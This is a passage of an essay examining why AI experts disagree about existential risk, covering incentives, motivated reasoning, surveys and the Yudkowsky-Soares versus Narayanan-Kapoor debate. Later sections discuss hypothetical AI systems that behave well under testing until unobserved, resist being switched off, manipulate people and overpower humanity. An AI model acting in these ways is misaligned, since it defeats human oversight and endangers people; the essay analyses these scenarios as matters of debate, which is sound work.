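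Some philosophers object that nobody can knowingly trade truth for comfort, because anyone who knew they were doing it would no longer hold the belief. Caplan answers that the trade is usually unspoken. By default, people believe what feels best, and they think critically only about questions where a mistake would hurt them. His best example is Stalin, who let the quack Trofim Lysenko wreck Soviet biology in the name of Marxism. When Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet atomic project, asked the physicist Igor Kurchatov whether relativity and quantum mechanics also conflicted with Marxist doctrine, Kurchatov replied that rejecting them would mean giving up the bomb. Stalin left the physicists alone. Caplan admits that examples can't prove his theory, but the logic of the incentives is hard to dispute.

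The theory also applies to people who are worried about AI. Someone who wrongly believes that AI will kill everyone by 2030 loses little by the mistake as long as he only talks about it. He loses more when he leaves a good job or stops saving for old age, which is one reason Coxon's resignation is better evidence of his sincerity than his posts are.

Caplan recommends betting as a test because people tend to examine a belief once they have to put money on it. A bet on extinction is hard to arrange because whoever bets on it could not collect if they won. In 2017 Caplan, a skeptic, solved this by paying Yudkowsky $100 in advance. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. These sums are too small to make either man examine his belief more carefully.

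### Chief executives

The result is different for someone like Huang, whose decisions matter far more than a researcher's. Suppose a chief executive would also put the risk at 10% if he looked into it, and that changing his mind would reduce the risk by a hundredth. His own chance of dying would fall by one in 1,000, from 10% to 9.9%. If his life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $10,000, a thousand times what the researcher gains.

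But $10 million is much too low a figure for a man with $10 billion. He might well give up $1 billion to escape a 1% chance of death, since he could live as before on the remaining $9 billion. At that rate, cutting his risk of death by one in 1,000 is worth $100 million to him. If conceding the danger would cost him less than that, he should concede it even if he cares about nobody else.

It could easily cost him more. A fall of just 1% in Nvidia's share price costs its shareholders $53 billion, and a real slowdown in AI would probably cost them much more. He may also have less influence than his position suggests, because his board could replace him and rivals would gladly take his customers. So a chief executive could gain or lose overall, depending on guesses that nobody can check. But he has a far stronger reason than the researcher to find out whether the danger is real, and the survival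 argument is strongest when applied to him.

When CBS News asked Huang why Americans should trust him on safety given Nvidia's incentives, he said that the company's success depends on the safe deployment of AI and that its value would otherwise fall. This gives Nvidia a good reason to prevent accidents that customers would survive and remember. It is a weaker safeguard against extinction, because investors' financial losses would be limited to their shares, however many people died, and they would have no chance to learn from the mistake. Huang also said that existing laws on liability and unauthorized entry are sufficient. Such laws make companies pay for ordinary damage, but they could not be enforced after an extinction.

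### A gamble that selfish people might take

People who believe the risk is real might still want to go ahead with advanced AI, because it could also lengthen their lives. The calculations so far have left this out. Suppose someone has 40 years left and would gain another 40 if advanced AI went well, perhaps because it cured the diseases of old age, but would die at once if it went badly. If the probability of disaster is x, he can expect (1 − x) × 80 years by going ahead and 40 by refusing. If he wants to maximize his expected years, he should go ahead whenever x is below 50%.

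The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make existential risk a subject of academic study, so his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) surprised many of his readers. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Bostrom supposes that success would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building superintelligence would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction was below 97%. If people gained only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

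His general condition is:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates without AI and after it succeeds, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life in each case. In the example with 40 extra years, m₁ is half of m₀, which gives the 50% limit. If life also became twice as good, the limit would rise to 75%.

Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. He allows for this by counting each additional year as worth somewhat less than the one before. When he uses a level of caution taken from health economics, the 50% limit falls to about 40%.

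People can also wait for AI to become safer, but they might die while waiting. Someone with 40 years left on average has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year. Suppose that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year. If the risk starts at 10%, a year's delay lowers it by one percentage point but carries a 2.5% chance of dying in the meantime, so in Bostrom's basic model a purely selfish person would go ahead at once. If the risk starts at 50%, a year's delay lowers it by five points, and the same person would wait about nine years, until the risk had fallen to roughly 19%. Someone more cautious about gambles would wait longer.

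A person who wants to live may therefore oppose a pause even if he thinks the risk is 10%. He would also have a motive to hide that estimate if he thought the gamble was good for him and that the public would refuse it. The survival argument can't rule out that kind of dishonesty. However, there is no evidence that Huang, Zuckerberg or LeCun reasons this way, and a healthy billionaire is unlikely to. Bostrom finds that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, while people who are already comfortable have more to lose. But he also mentions that some people may want AGI sooner for glory, profit or influence.

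Bostrom says he counts only people alive today. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than humanity as a whole should. Suppose that 10²³ people could live in the future if humanity survives. At today's rate of 170,000 deaths a day, a ten-year delay would lose about 620 million lives. If the delay cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 10²¹ future lives on average, which is more than a trillion times as many.

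Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who is among the concerned, objects in *Full speed ahead!* to Bostrom's choice of whom to count. He says that he cares about future generations and that a calculation of people's interests should include what they actually want. He suspects most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent.

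People who care about the future and agree exactly on the size of the risk could still disagree about whether to slow AI development. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that if AI systems replaced humanity, it would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive but would not necessarily prevent the vast number of future lives. That argument depends on whether the lives of AI systems would be worth as much as human ones, and people could disagree about that.

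### Skeptics who have little to gain

Many skeptics have no fortune in AI to protect. Alexander cites the latest AI Impacts survey to show that people worry about AI without being paid to. The survey also counts against the charge that skeptics are protecting their money, because a quarter of its mostly academic respondents put the risk at 1% or less. Some of them may hope for a job or a grant from an AI company, but they can hardly all be protecting a financial interest.

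The disagreement also predates most of the money in AI. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups about the effects of human-level AI for their survey *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. People who attended conferences on AGI gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 24%, and people who attended conferences on the theory of AI gave it 18%. Members of a Greek AI association gave 6%, and a group of the most-cited AI researchers gave 8%. These lower figures are too high to count as dismissal, but technical researchers were already much less worried than theorists.

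Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that today's methods will lead to AGI, thinks extinction is unlikely but wants much stricter regulation of AI companies, a position those companies would not pay him to take. The philosophy paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges leading arguments for existential risk from AI, and notes that doubts about such threats make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive. A philosopher who already cared about those causes might welcome that conclusion, but would have little money to gain from it.

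Superforecasters give lower estimates than most AI experts, and few of them have any connection to the industry. They have reputations for accuracy to protect, which should make them careful. But concern for reputation also favors low estimates, because a forecaster who wrongly predicts extinction will be criticized for years, while nobody would be left to criticize one who wrongly dismissed it.

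## Can interests shape sincere beliefs?

People can sincerely believe something because it suits them. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, and the people doing it don't notice that they are favoring the conclusion they want. If it is common among AI experts, interests could divide them even if nobody is lying. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he believes what he says, and the survival argument is some evidence that Huang does too, but neither shows how they formed their beliefs.

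### How a wish becomes a belief

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguished wanting the right answer from wanting a particular answer. People who expected to have to justify their judgments to others, and had no reason to prefer one judgment over another, usually thought harder and made fewer common mistakes. People who want a particular answer may also think hard, but in a one-sided way.

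According to Kunda, someone who wants to reach a conclusion tries to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. He searches his memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion, without noticing that he is skipping others. He then combines what he finds, sometimes into a new theory. If the case seems good enough, he accepts the conclusion and feels that he has been objective. Otherwise, he accepts the answer he didn't want.

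Kunda and two colleagues found signs of this lopsided search. They led some people to think introversion was desirable and others to think extraversion was, then asked them for memories of their own behavior. The first group came up with more introverted memories. But people could not believe whatever they liked, since even extraverts who had a reason to see themselves as introverted still rated themselves as considerably more outgoing than introverts did.

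People also examine unwelcome evidence more critically. In another of Kunda's experiments, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and women showed it only when the article described the risk as serious. In a later experiment, people who read an unwelcome study about caffeine and disease listed fewer strengths in its methods than other readers. They could still tell the stronger parts of the study from the weaker ones, but they rated all of them lower.

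Readers of AI Impacts' surveys could do the same. One who hopes that AI is safe may remember that only 10% of the researchers replied to the latest survey. One who makes a living warning about AI may remember that in 2023, respondents who had barely thought about the subject were just as worried as the rest. Both facts are correct, so both readers can feel that they are being fair.

People can easily see this bias where there is none, though. In a well-known 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and the other that it did not. After reading one study, but not yet any criticisms of it, people on both sides moved toward its conclusion. Once they had read both studies and the criticisms, each side found more fault with the study it disagreed with, and they ended up further apart. Kunda points out that this may have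 had nothing to do with what they wanted, because someone who has good reason to think a claim is false also has good reason to suspect a study that supports it. She thought other experiments, including her own on caffeine, made this explanation hard to accept for motivated reasoning in general, but she called the evidence for the biased search itself "mostly indirect". When skeptics and the concerned judge each other's evidence harshly, they may be protecting a belief they like or may simply have started from different beliefs.

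Higher stakes may not stop interests from shaping beliefs. Caplan's theory of rational irrationality implies that people think more carefully when a mistake would hurt them more. Kunda suspected that people who favor an answer might use the extra thought to find better justifications for it, though nobody had seriously tested this when she wrote. If she was right, a chief executive could study the risk from AI at length and become more confident for bad reasons. Expertise doesn't fully protect people either. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan mentions research in which expert scientists, at least sometimes, judged evidence by whether it supported the exciting conclusion they hoped for.

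### Evidence from medicine and politics

Medicine has some of the best measurements of how much interests matter. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, last updated in 2017, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked well, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If 50% of the other studies found that a product worked well, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. By the usual standards, the sponsored studies were at least as careful, and they were better at blinding (keeping participants or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment), so a reader who checked only for careless methods would miss the bias.

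These ratios don't measure sincere belief alone. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists ways a sponsor can influence a study, including through its question, design, analysis, and the choice of which results to publish. A company could do any of this on purpose. It might also pay mainly for trials of drugs it has good reason to think will work.

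Another of Cochrane's figures is closer to a measure of motivated reasoning. The conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results only 0.83 times as often as those of other studies. If 90% of independent studies reached conclusions that matched their results, about 75% of sponsored studies would. This ratio comes from only six papers, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.98. But it suggests that people with an interest can describe results too favorably even when readers can check them. Readers can't check a forecast about superintelligence in the same way. If Kunda is right that people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it, AI experts have more room for bias than drug researchers do.

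Research on politics mostly found weaker effects. In a 1991 review, the political psychologists David Sears and Carolyn Funk concluded that material self-interest usually has little influence on people's political opinions, except when the stakes are large and clear. Weeden and Kurzban (2017), in *Self‐Interest Is Often a Major Determinant of Issue Attitudes*, disagree. In an article for ProSocial World, they compare unemployed Americans with Americans who work full time. Over half of the unemployed wanted more spending on unemployment benefits, compared with about a quarter of the full-time workers. They also think researchers define self-interest too narrowly. A worker who fears losing his job next year has an interest in unemployment benefits today, and a member of a religious minority has an interest in laws against discrimination.

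Caplan, in *Rejoinder to Weeden*, insists that such comparisons must control for other differences between the groups, such as ideology. He says he would change his mind if ideology turned out to matter little and if controlling for it shrank the effects of self-interest by less than a quarter. This is a demanding test, because people may adopt an ideology partly because it serves their interests, and controlling for it would then hide some of the effect of those interests. Similarly, a researcher who compared only experts who agreed about how hard AI is to control would miss any influence their interests had on that belief.

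Kurzban concedes, in Penn Arts & Sciences Magazine's *Democracy May Be Less Deliberative Than You Think*, that self-interest may not matter "in domains distant from everyday concerns". Human extinction is far from most people's everyday concerns, but it is closer to those of an AI researcher whose next grant or promotion depends on what people think of AI.

People also tend to overestimate how selfish others are. In *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, Lyu, Ho and colleagues (2021) successfully replicated two 1998 studies of this tendency. According to FORRT's *The disparity between the actual and assumed power of self-interest*, participants overestimated how much payment affects people's willingness to give blood and how much being a smoker affects people's views on smoking policy. Someone who feels sure that an AI expert's views follow from his salary may be making the same mistake.

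### What AI experts might want to believe

A chipmaker and a safety nonprofit have opposite financial interests in how dangerous people think AI is. An engineer at Anthropic may be most comfortable with a belief in between, that AI is dangerous enough for the world to need a careful company but not so dangerous that he ought to quit.

Reputation makes it hard for people on either side to change their minds. A professor who has told his students for years that the danger is science fiction would be embarrassed to take it back, and so would an activist who has told everyone that the world is about to end. People also like to feel important. If AI may kill everyone and only a few people are trying to prevent it, those people have some of the most important jobs in history. But an engineer who expects AI to cure cancer can feel much the same about his own work.

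Loyalty can also influence what people believe. A person whose friends all work on AI safety risks losing friends if he decides that the danger is exaggerated. Young academics have a reason to dismiss the subject if their departments laugh at it.

Nearly everyone wants to live, and so has a reason to hope that the skeptics are right. Kunda describes a 1951 experiment in which children guessed whether they would draw a picture card from a mixed pack. More of them expected a picture when it would win them a point than when it would lose them one, even though they knew how many pictures the pack contained. If adults think about AI in this way, the wish to survive would lead people on both sides to underestimate the risk.

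The dread of having made something terrible gives people who built the technology another reason to avoid the subject. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio (2023) asks how generally rational colleagues who share humanist values can disagree so strongly about existential risk, and he looks for part of the answer in psychology, including his own. For most of his career, he writes, he did not think about how people might misuse his research, because the results seemed so far from human abilities and the work was purely academic. He now considers this "wrong and short-sighted", and thinks he paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI.

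The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 shook him. According to TIME, he took all winter and much of the spring to adjust to how quickly AI might surpass people. He told the magazine that it was "very challenging psychologically" to realize that work he had thought would be great for humanity might be catastrophic, and he compared it to learning that you have been building a bomb.

Bengio's account makes it plausible that dread keeps some researchers from looking closely at the risk, but it is only one man's memory of his earlier thinking. In experiments Kunda describes, people who had just heard that brushing their teeth was bad for them remembered brushing less often than people who had heard it was good. Someone who has changed his mind about AI might likewise remember his old view as more careless than it was. Bengio's stated reason for not worrying was also respectable for most of his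 career, because AI systems then could do very little.

Bengio's current view seems to go against his wishes. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he says that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". This counts in his favor, though perhaps not by much, because people engaged in motivated reasoning don't notice what is influencing them. A determined critic could say that Bengio enjoys being a prophet, but could also find a flattering or profitable reason for anyone else's view, including LeCun's. When a theory can explain every opinion this easily, we can't use it to tell whose opinion is biased. Kahan warns in *Discover* that people who see motivated reasoning only in their opponents may be doing it themselves.

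### Do jobs change beliefs, or do beliefs decide jobs?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked AI experts how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27, and people in industry 3.57. We would expect this pattern if people came to believe whatever their jobs rewarded, but also if they chose jobs that matched what they already believed.

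Job choice can create a large gap in risk estimates between AI safety researchers and their peers, even if no employer changes anyone's mind. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 young researchers put the risk at 30%, while the other 900 put it at 1%. Half of the worried ones take jobs in AI safety, and so do nine of the others. In a survey, the 59 people in safety jobs would give an average estimate of about 26%, roughly ten times the average of about 2.5% among the remaining 941.

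The best way to tell these explanations apart would be to ask the same people for their risk estimates before and after they change employers. If jobs change beliefs, researchers who join an AI company should move toward their new colleagues' views, and move further than similar applicants the company rejected. If people instead choose jobs that fit their beliefs, those who join should already have differed from those who never applied, and their views should stay about the same afterward. There seems to be no published study of this kind.

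Amodei, Hinton and LeCun each stayed on the same side of the debate after leaving an employer, but three famous careers don't settle whether interests shape beliefs. Bengio's case is the most informative. He became worried soon after a striking new system appeared, while he was still a professor in Montreal, so a change in who paid him can't explain his change of mind.

If company pay were the main cause of skepticism, academics, who have less at stake, should be much less skeptical than people in industry. In Field's survey they were only slightly less skeptical, and only about 18 respondents worked in industry, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

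Selection can also distort studies that compare forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters spent months estimating existential risks and trying to persuade each other. The organizers chose 80 experts from hundreds of volunteers. They reported that about 42% of these experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working on causes related to existential risk.

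One critic argued that these experts were probably unusual in personality as well. A long forecasting tournament is a normal hobby for a superforecaster but a strange one for a biologist or a computer scientist, so the experts who agree to it may be unusually open to strange ideas, such as the idea that AI could kill everyone. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters, which fits the view that the tournament suited experts less well. If the critic is right, the experts in the tournament were more worried than experts in general. The argument is only a reasonable guess until someone uses a personality test to check whether more open participants give higher estimates.

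### When a motive is a reason to doubt someone

Suppose someone says that Huang thinks AI is safe only because he sells chips, and that AI must therefore be dangerous. Philosophers call this the genetic fallacy, which means judging whether a belief is true by where it came from. Even if Huang's business fully explains his opinion, the business has no bearing on what a superintelligence would do.

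A motive does matter when we take someone's word for something. Suppose an unbiased expert would call the risk tiny 80% of the time if it is tiny, and 20% of the time if it is not. A listener who starts at 50% should be 80% confident that the risk is tiny after hearing him say so. Now suppose another expert has an interest in calling the risk tiny, and there is a 50% chance that this interest alone decides what he says. If he otherwise answers as the unbiased expert would, he will call the risk tiny 90% of the time if it is, and 60% of the time if it is not. The listener should then be only 60% confident. If the expert's interest always decided what he said, the listener should stay at 50%.

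However biased the expert is, hearing him say the risk is tiny should never leave the listener less than 50% confident that it is. A worthless assurance or warning about AI is not evidence for the opposite claim. If the same expert said the risk was *not* tiny, the listener should take him as seriously as the unbiased expert, because his interest would never have led him to say that.

Arguments are different, because we can often check them without trusting the person who makes them. Xing argues that an engineered virus would fail if a single piece were out of place, and a virologist can judge that claim without knowing who pays Xing. Likewise, the argument for instrumental convergence is no weaker when a nonprofit uses it to raise money.

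An honest person with an interest may still mislead us by what he leaves out. If Kunda is right, he will more easily remember arguments for his own side, so he might give five sound arguments and never think of a sixth that goes against him. The remedy is to listen to his opponents as well. Some arguments also depend on judgments that outsiders can't easily check. When an engineer argues that developers will find and fix dangerous faults in time, he relies partly on his own sense of how such projects go, and a listener has some reason to ask what he stands to gain.

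### How much of the disagreement could interests explain?

Suppose two researchers would both put the risk at 5% if neither had a stake in the answer. Their interests would have to multiply one estimate by five and divide the other by five to move them to 25% and 1%, the upper and lower quartiles in AI Impacts' 2024 survey. A serious bias that doubled one estimate and halved the other would move them only to 10% and 2.5%, a fourfold difference instead of a twenty-five-fold one.

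The results from medicine also suggest a limited effect. Sponsorship raises the share of studies with favorable results. If interests raised the share of researchers who put the risk at 1% or less by as much, that share would go from 25% to about 32%. The comparison is rough, and the effect on AI forecasts could be larger because they are hard to check. But it would have to be several times larger to explain most of the disagreement.

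Most of the researchers in the survey were academics, whose interests differ much less than those of a chip company and a safety nonprofit. If interests were the main cause of the disagreement, academics would mostly agree with each other. They don't, so interests probably explain only a small part of their disagreement. Interests could explain more of the gap between people who work on AI safety and those in the rest of the industry, although much of that gap might exist because people choose jobs that fit the views they already hold.

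Interests may do more to sustain the disagreement than they did to start it. A student with no stake in the answer might decide that AI is dangerous, or that it isn't. Ten years later, his career, reputation and friendships may all depend on his having been right. He would then have an incentive to judge any evidence against his view harshly.

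## What do the two sides believe differently about AI?

Two academics with similar salaries and training, and no stake in an AI company, can still disagree on whether the existential risk is 1% or 25%. People this far apart usually disagree about at least one of five things: whether advanced AI will be a tool or an agent with goals of its own, how soon and how suddenly it will become far more capable than people, how hard it is to align, whether it could overpower humanity, and whether society would react in time.

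Two works from 2025 take opposite sides on nearly all of these questions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the case for concern. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the skeptical case. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to be like electricity or the internet, which changed the economy enormously, but over decades and under human control.

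### A tool or an agent?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies will end up with agents even if they only want tools, because training rewards systems for completing hard tasks, which requires finding ways around obstacles. They call this behavior "wanting" and don't think it requires feelings or consciousness.

LeCun thinks people who argue like this confuse intelligence with ambition. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs his reasoning from a 2024 interview on Lex Fridman's podcast. LeCun said that the desire to dominate is hardwired into social species, that people have no significant incentive to build it into AI, and that they have good reasons to make AI submissive.

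This answers a cruder argument than the one Yudkowsky and Soares make. They argue that instrumental convergence would give a system a reason to resist being switched off even if it had no urge to dominate. LeCun has a better reply, that developers can make obedience part of the goal. But he was describing a design he calls objective-driven AI, which could have explicit rules such as obeying humans, and he thinks nobody can control large language models this way. That doesn't alarm him, because he doesn't expect language models to become superintelligent, but it makes his reply less reassuring about today's products.

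Field found that many other experts divide along the same line. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale of 1 to 5. Respondents who thought future AIs would be tools without their own goals also tended to think that people overstate catastrophic risks and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this the view of AI as a "controllable tool". People with the opposite view, of AI as an "uncontrollable agent", think that advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

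Many experts don't fit neatly into either group. In the survey, 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have thought both. The average ratings also differ much more on some statements than on others:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
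| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The three groups nearly agree about whether advanced AIs will try to preserve themselves. They disagree far more about whether people could still turn such AIs off. An expert can therefore expect AIs to try to preserve themselves and not be very worried, as long as he thinks people could still turn them off. The safety researchers' average ratings should be treated with some caution because they are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests they probably come from only seven people.

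### How soon, and how suddenly?

In their 2025 forecast *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and their co-authors describe a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Each generation of AI then helps build the next one faster, and superintelligence arrives around the end of that year. At that pace, developers would have months to find the kinds of faults that engineers in other fields spent decades fixing.

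Narayanan and Kapoor think a laboratory breakthrough is only the first step. Someone then has to turn it into useful products, and people and organizations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. Hospitals will also be slow to hand important decisions to AI, because its mistakes can kill people.

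They are persuasive about the economy as a whole, but less so about AI companies, which can use a new system in their own research as soon as it works. The disagreement is then about whether AI research can speed up enormously without waiting for slower changes outside those companies. Some of the podcast guests whose arguments Koçak and colleagues collected doubt that it can. Two said that the necessary computing infrastructure takes years to build. Another pointed out that science already improves its own tools, yet needs exponentially more resources to keep producing results at a steady rate, and he expected self-improving AI to hit the same kind of bottleneck.

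Gary Marcus doubts that today's methods will get that far. He has long argued that language models are unreliable in situations unlike their training data, and that making them bigger won't fix this. Only 27% of Field's respondents thought that existing methods could produce AGI, which the survey defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. However, the survey came out in early 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since.

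Even if Marcus is right, he hasn't refuted Yudkowsky and Soares. They don't commit to a date, because they think the outcome is easy to predict but the timing is hard. A superintelligence built by some other method in 2060 would worry them just as much.

For the other two teams, timing matters more. In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor joined Kokotajlo and some of his co-authors in publishing a list of points they agreed on. Both teams accepted that AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds a system that matches the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, and that AI would no longer be normal if such a system arrived in the near future. Much of their disagreement is therefore about when, or whether, such a system will arrive.

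### Is alignment hard?

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution. Natural selection favored humans who passed on their genes, but humans came to want sex and sweet food, and when they had the technology, they invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. Similarly, developers might train an AI to be helpful but end up with one that wants something else, which happened to produce helpful behavior during training. Nobody would see the difference until the AI had new options.

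Skeptics think developers would notice a dangerous flaw long before it could cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies have strong reasons not to put an unproven system in charge of anything important. They say an AI that misread its instructions badly enough to endanger the world would first misread them in some minor job, and its owners would fix it or scrap it. LeCun compares AI with turbojets, which became safer as engineers refined them.

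Four podcast guests went further and argued that a truly intelligent system would weigh many goals against each other, so it could not pursue a single goal to the point of catastrophe. This argument is weak because understanding what somebody wants is different from wanting it too. For example, biologists know that natural selection favors leaving more descendants, but many of them still use contraception.

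The argument from gradual testing is much stronger, but it depends on an AI's early failures resembling its later ones, as a jet engine's usually do. That would not hold for an AI that can tell when people are testing it and behaves well until it no longer has to. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is why alignment is so unlike ordinary engineering. In their view, developers can practice only on systems too weak to take over, and then have to succeed on the first try with one that is strong enough. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as another engineering problem, which researchers can study in today's systems. Both pairs could be right, since an engineering problem can still be too hard to solve in the time available.

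### Could an AI overpower humanity?

A person playing the best chess program can predict that it will win, but not which moves it will make. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would likewise lose a conflict with a superintelligence, though they can't say exactly how. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that intelligence isn't the same as power, by which they mean the ability to change the world. They argue that humans became powerful mainly through technology, not larger brains, and that AI is one more technology that will add to human power.

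In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues looked at how one species drives another extinct, whether by competing for the same resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or changing the environment so much that it can't survive. They found that none of these applied to AI at the time. AI needs people to supply its electricity, raw materials, chips and networks. They argue that until the mines, power plants, chip factories and shipping are all automated, a superintelligence would want to keep humans alive, just as humans want to keep the plants that produce their oxygen.

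This argument assumes that the AI would plan ahead to protect what it needs, as the thesis of instrumental convergence predicts. But such an AI might also cooperate for years while people automated the mines and factories for it. Its dependence on people would then only delay extinction. And although an AI that needed human workers would have a reason to keep them alive, it might still control them.

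Anyone who expects a sudden takeover has to explain how an AI would run the physical economy immediately afterward. Richards and colleagues note that robotics has progressed much more slowly than software, which can copy itself almost instantly. An AI could perhaps trick or pay people to do the physical work. To prepare for that, Richards and colleagues would teach people to recognize manipulation by AI, much as companies train their staff to recognize phishing emails. This is sensible protection against today's scams, but it may not work against a system far better at persuasion than any human.

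### Would society react in time?

Richards and colleagues think people would have plenty of warning and could intervene at each major step toward a fully automated economy, or at any attempt to give AI control over weapons of mass destruction. But people have to be willing to stop, and a company or country that stops alone may lose to one that doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international treaty that halts the development of more powerful AI everywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient, so that it can absorb accidents and attacks.

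The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts that a panel of AI experts and superforecasters made in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, even though superforecasters have usually put the existential risk lower than experts do.

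Someone can expect several bad AI accidents and still put the existential risk very low if they think accidents will make people more careful. Some panelists expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI killed a tenth of humanity. Somebody who thinks governments will ignore the warnings, or that a capable AI won't give any, will put the risk much higher.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not meet the survey's definition because Anthropic had already released both models. Optimists can point out that a government did act, while pessimists can point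 out that it acted only after the models were released.

### Are skeptics unfamiliar with the arguments?

Field suspects that a good deal of skepticism comes from not knowing the research on AI safety. Survey respondents who knew less about instrumental convergence were more likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. Of those who knew well or fairly well what scalable oversight is (the study of how people could supervise AIs more capable than themselves), 15% thought that we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

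Familiarity with instrumental convergence is only weakly correlated with people's answers (−0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one). Squaring the correlation shows that familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The direction of causation is also unclear. Learning about the concept may make people worry, but people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it and pick up the vocabulary, while those who find the first few arguments silly will probably stop reading.

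A handful of safety researchers could also produce much of the pattern. About 23 respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 29% of them thought that future AIs would be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the rest. Suppose eight of those 23 were safety researchers, and only one of the eight held that view. If the other 15 held it as often as respondents who didn't know the concept well, about six of them would hold it. The total would be seven out of 23, or 30%, almost exactly what Field found, even though knowing about instrumental convergence hadn't changed anyone's view. Most of the safety researchers actually surveyed came from the Cambridge fellowship program that funded the survey, so they may not be typical of their field.

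Field's paper is also inconsistent about how familiar experts were with instrumental convergence. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it, but in the results section 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. A table shows that 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it, so at least 37% had heard of it, and the true share is probably higher. A majority didn't know much about the concept, but the abstract understates their familiarity with it.

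The survey included a small experiment that tests more directly whether arguments change minds. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short readings. One was by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who is worried about alignment, and another was a news article on AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the change was small enough to be due to chance, and different readings had similar effects. Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, and a few minutes of reading is a weak test. Still, the result fits AI Impacts' 2023 finding that researchers who had barely thought about the subject were as worried as the rest. Unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain why some experts are skeptical, but not why skeptics like LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor are, since they have spent years answering those arguments.

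### What do opposing arguments actually disagree about?

Koçak and colleagues studied what people said in their own words, rather than how experts reacted to survey statements written by someone else. They used nearly 500 episodes of Fridman's podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarized what each guest said about the effects of AI and then split it into conclusions and premises. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared their work and made the final decision at each step.

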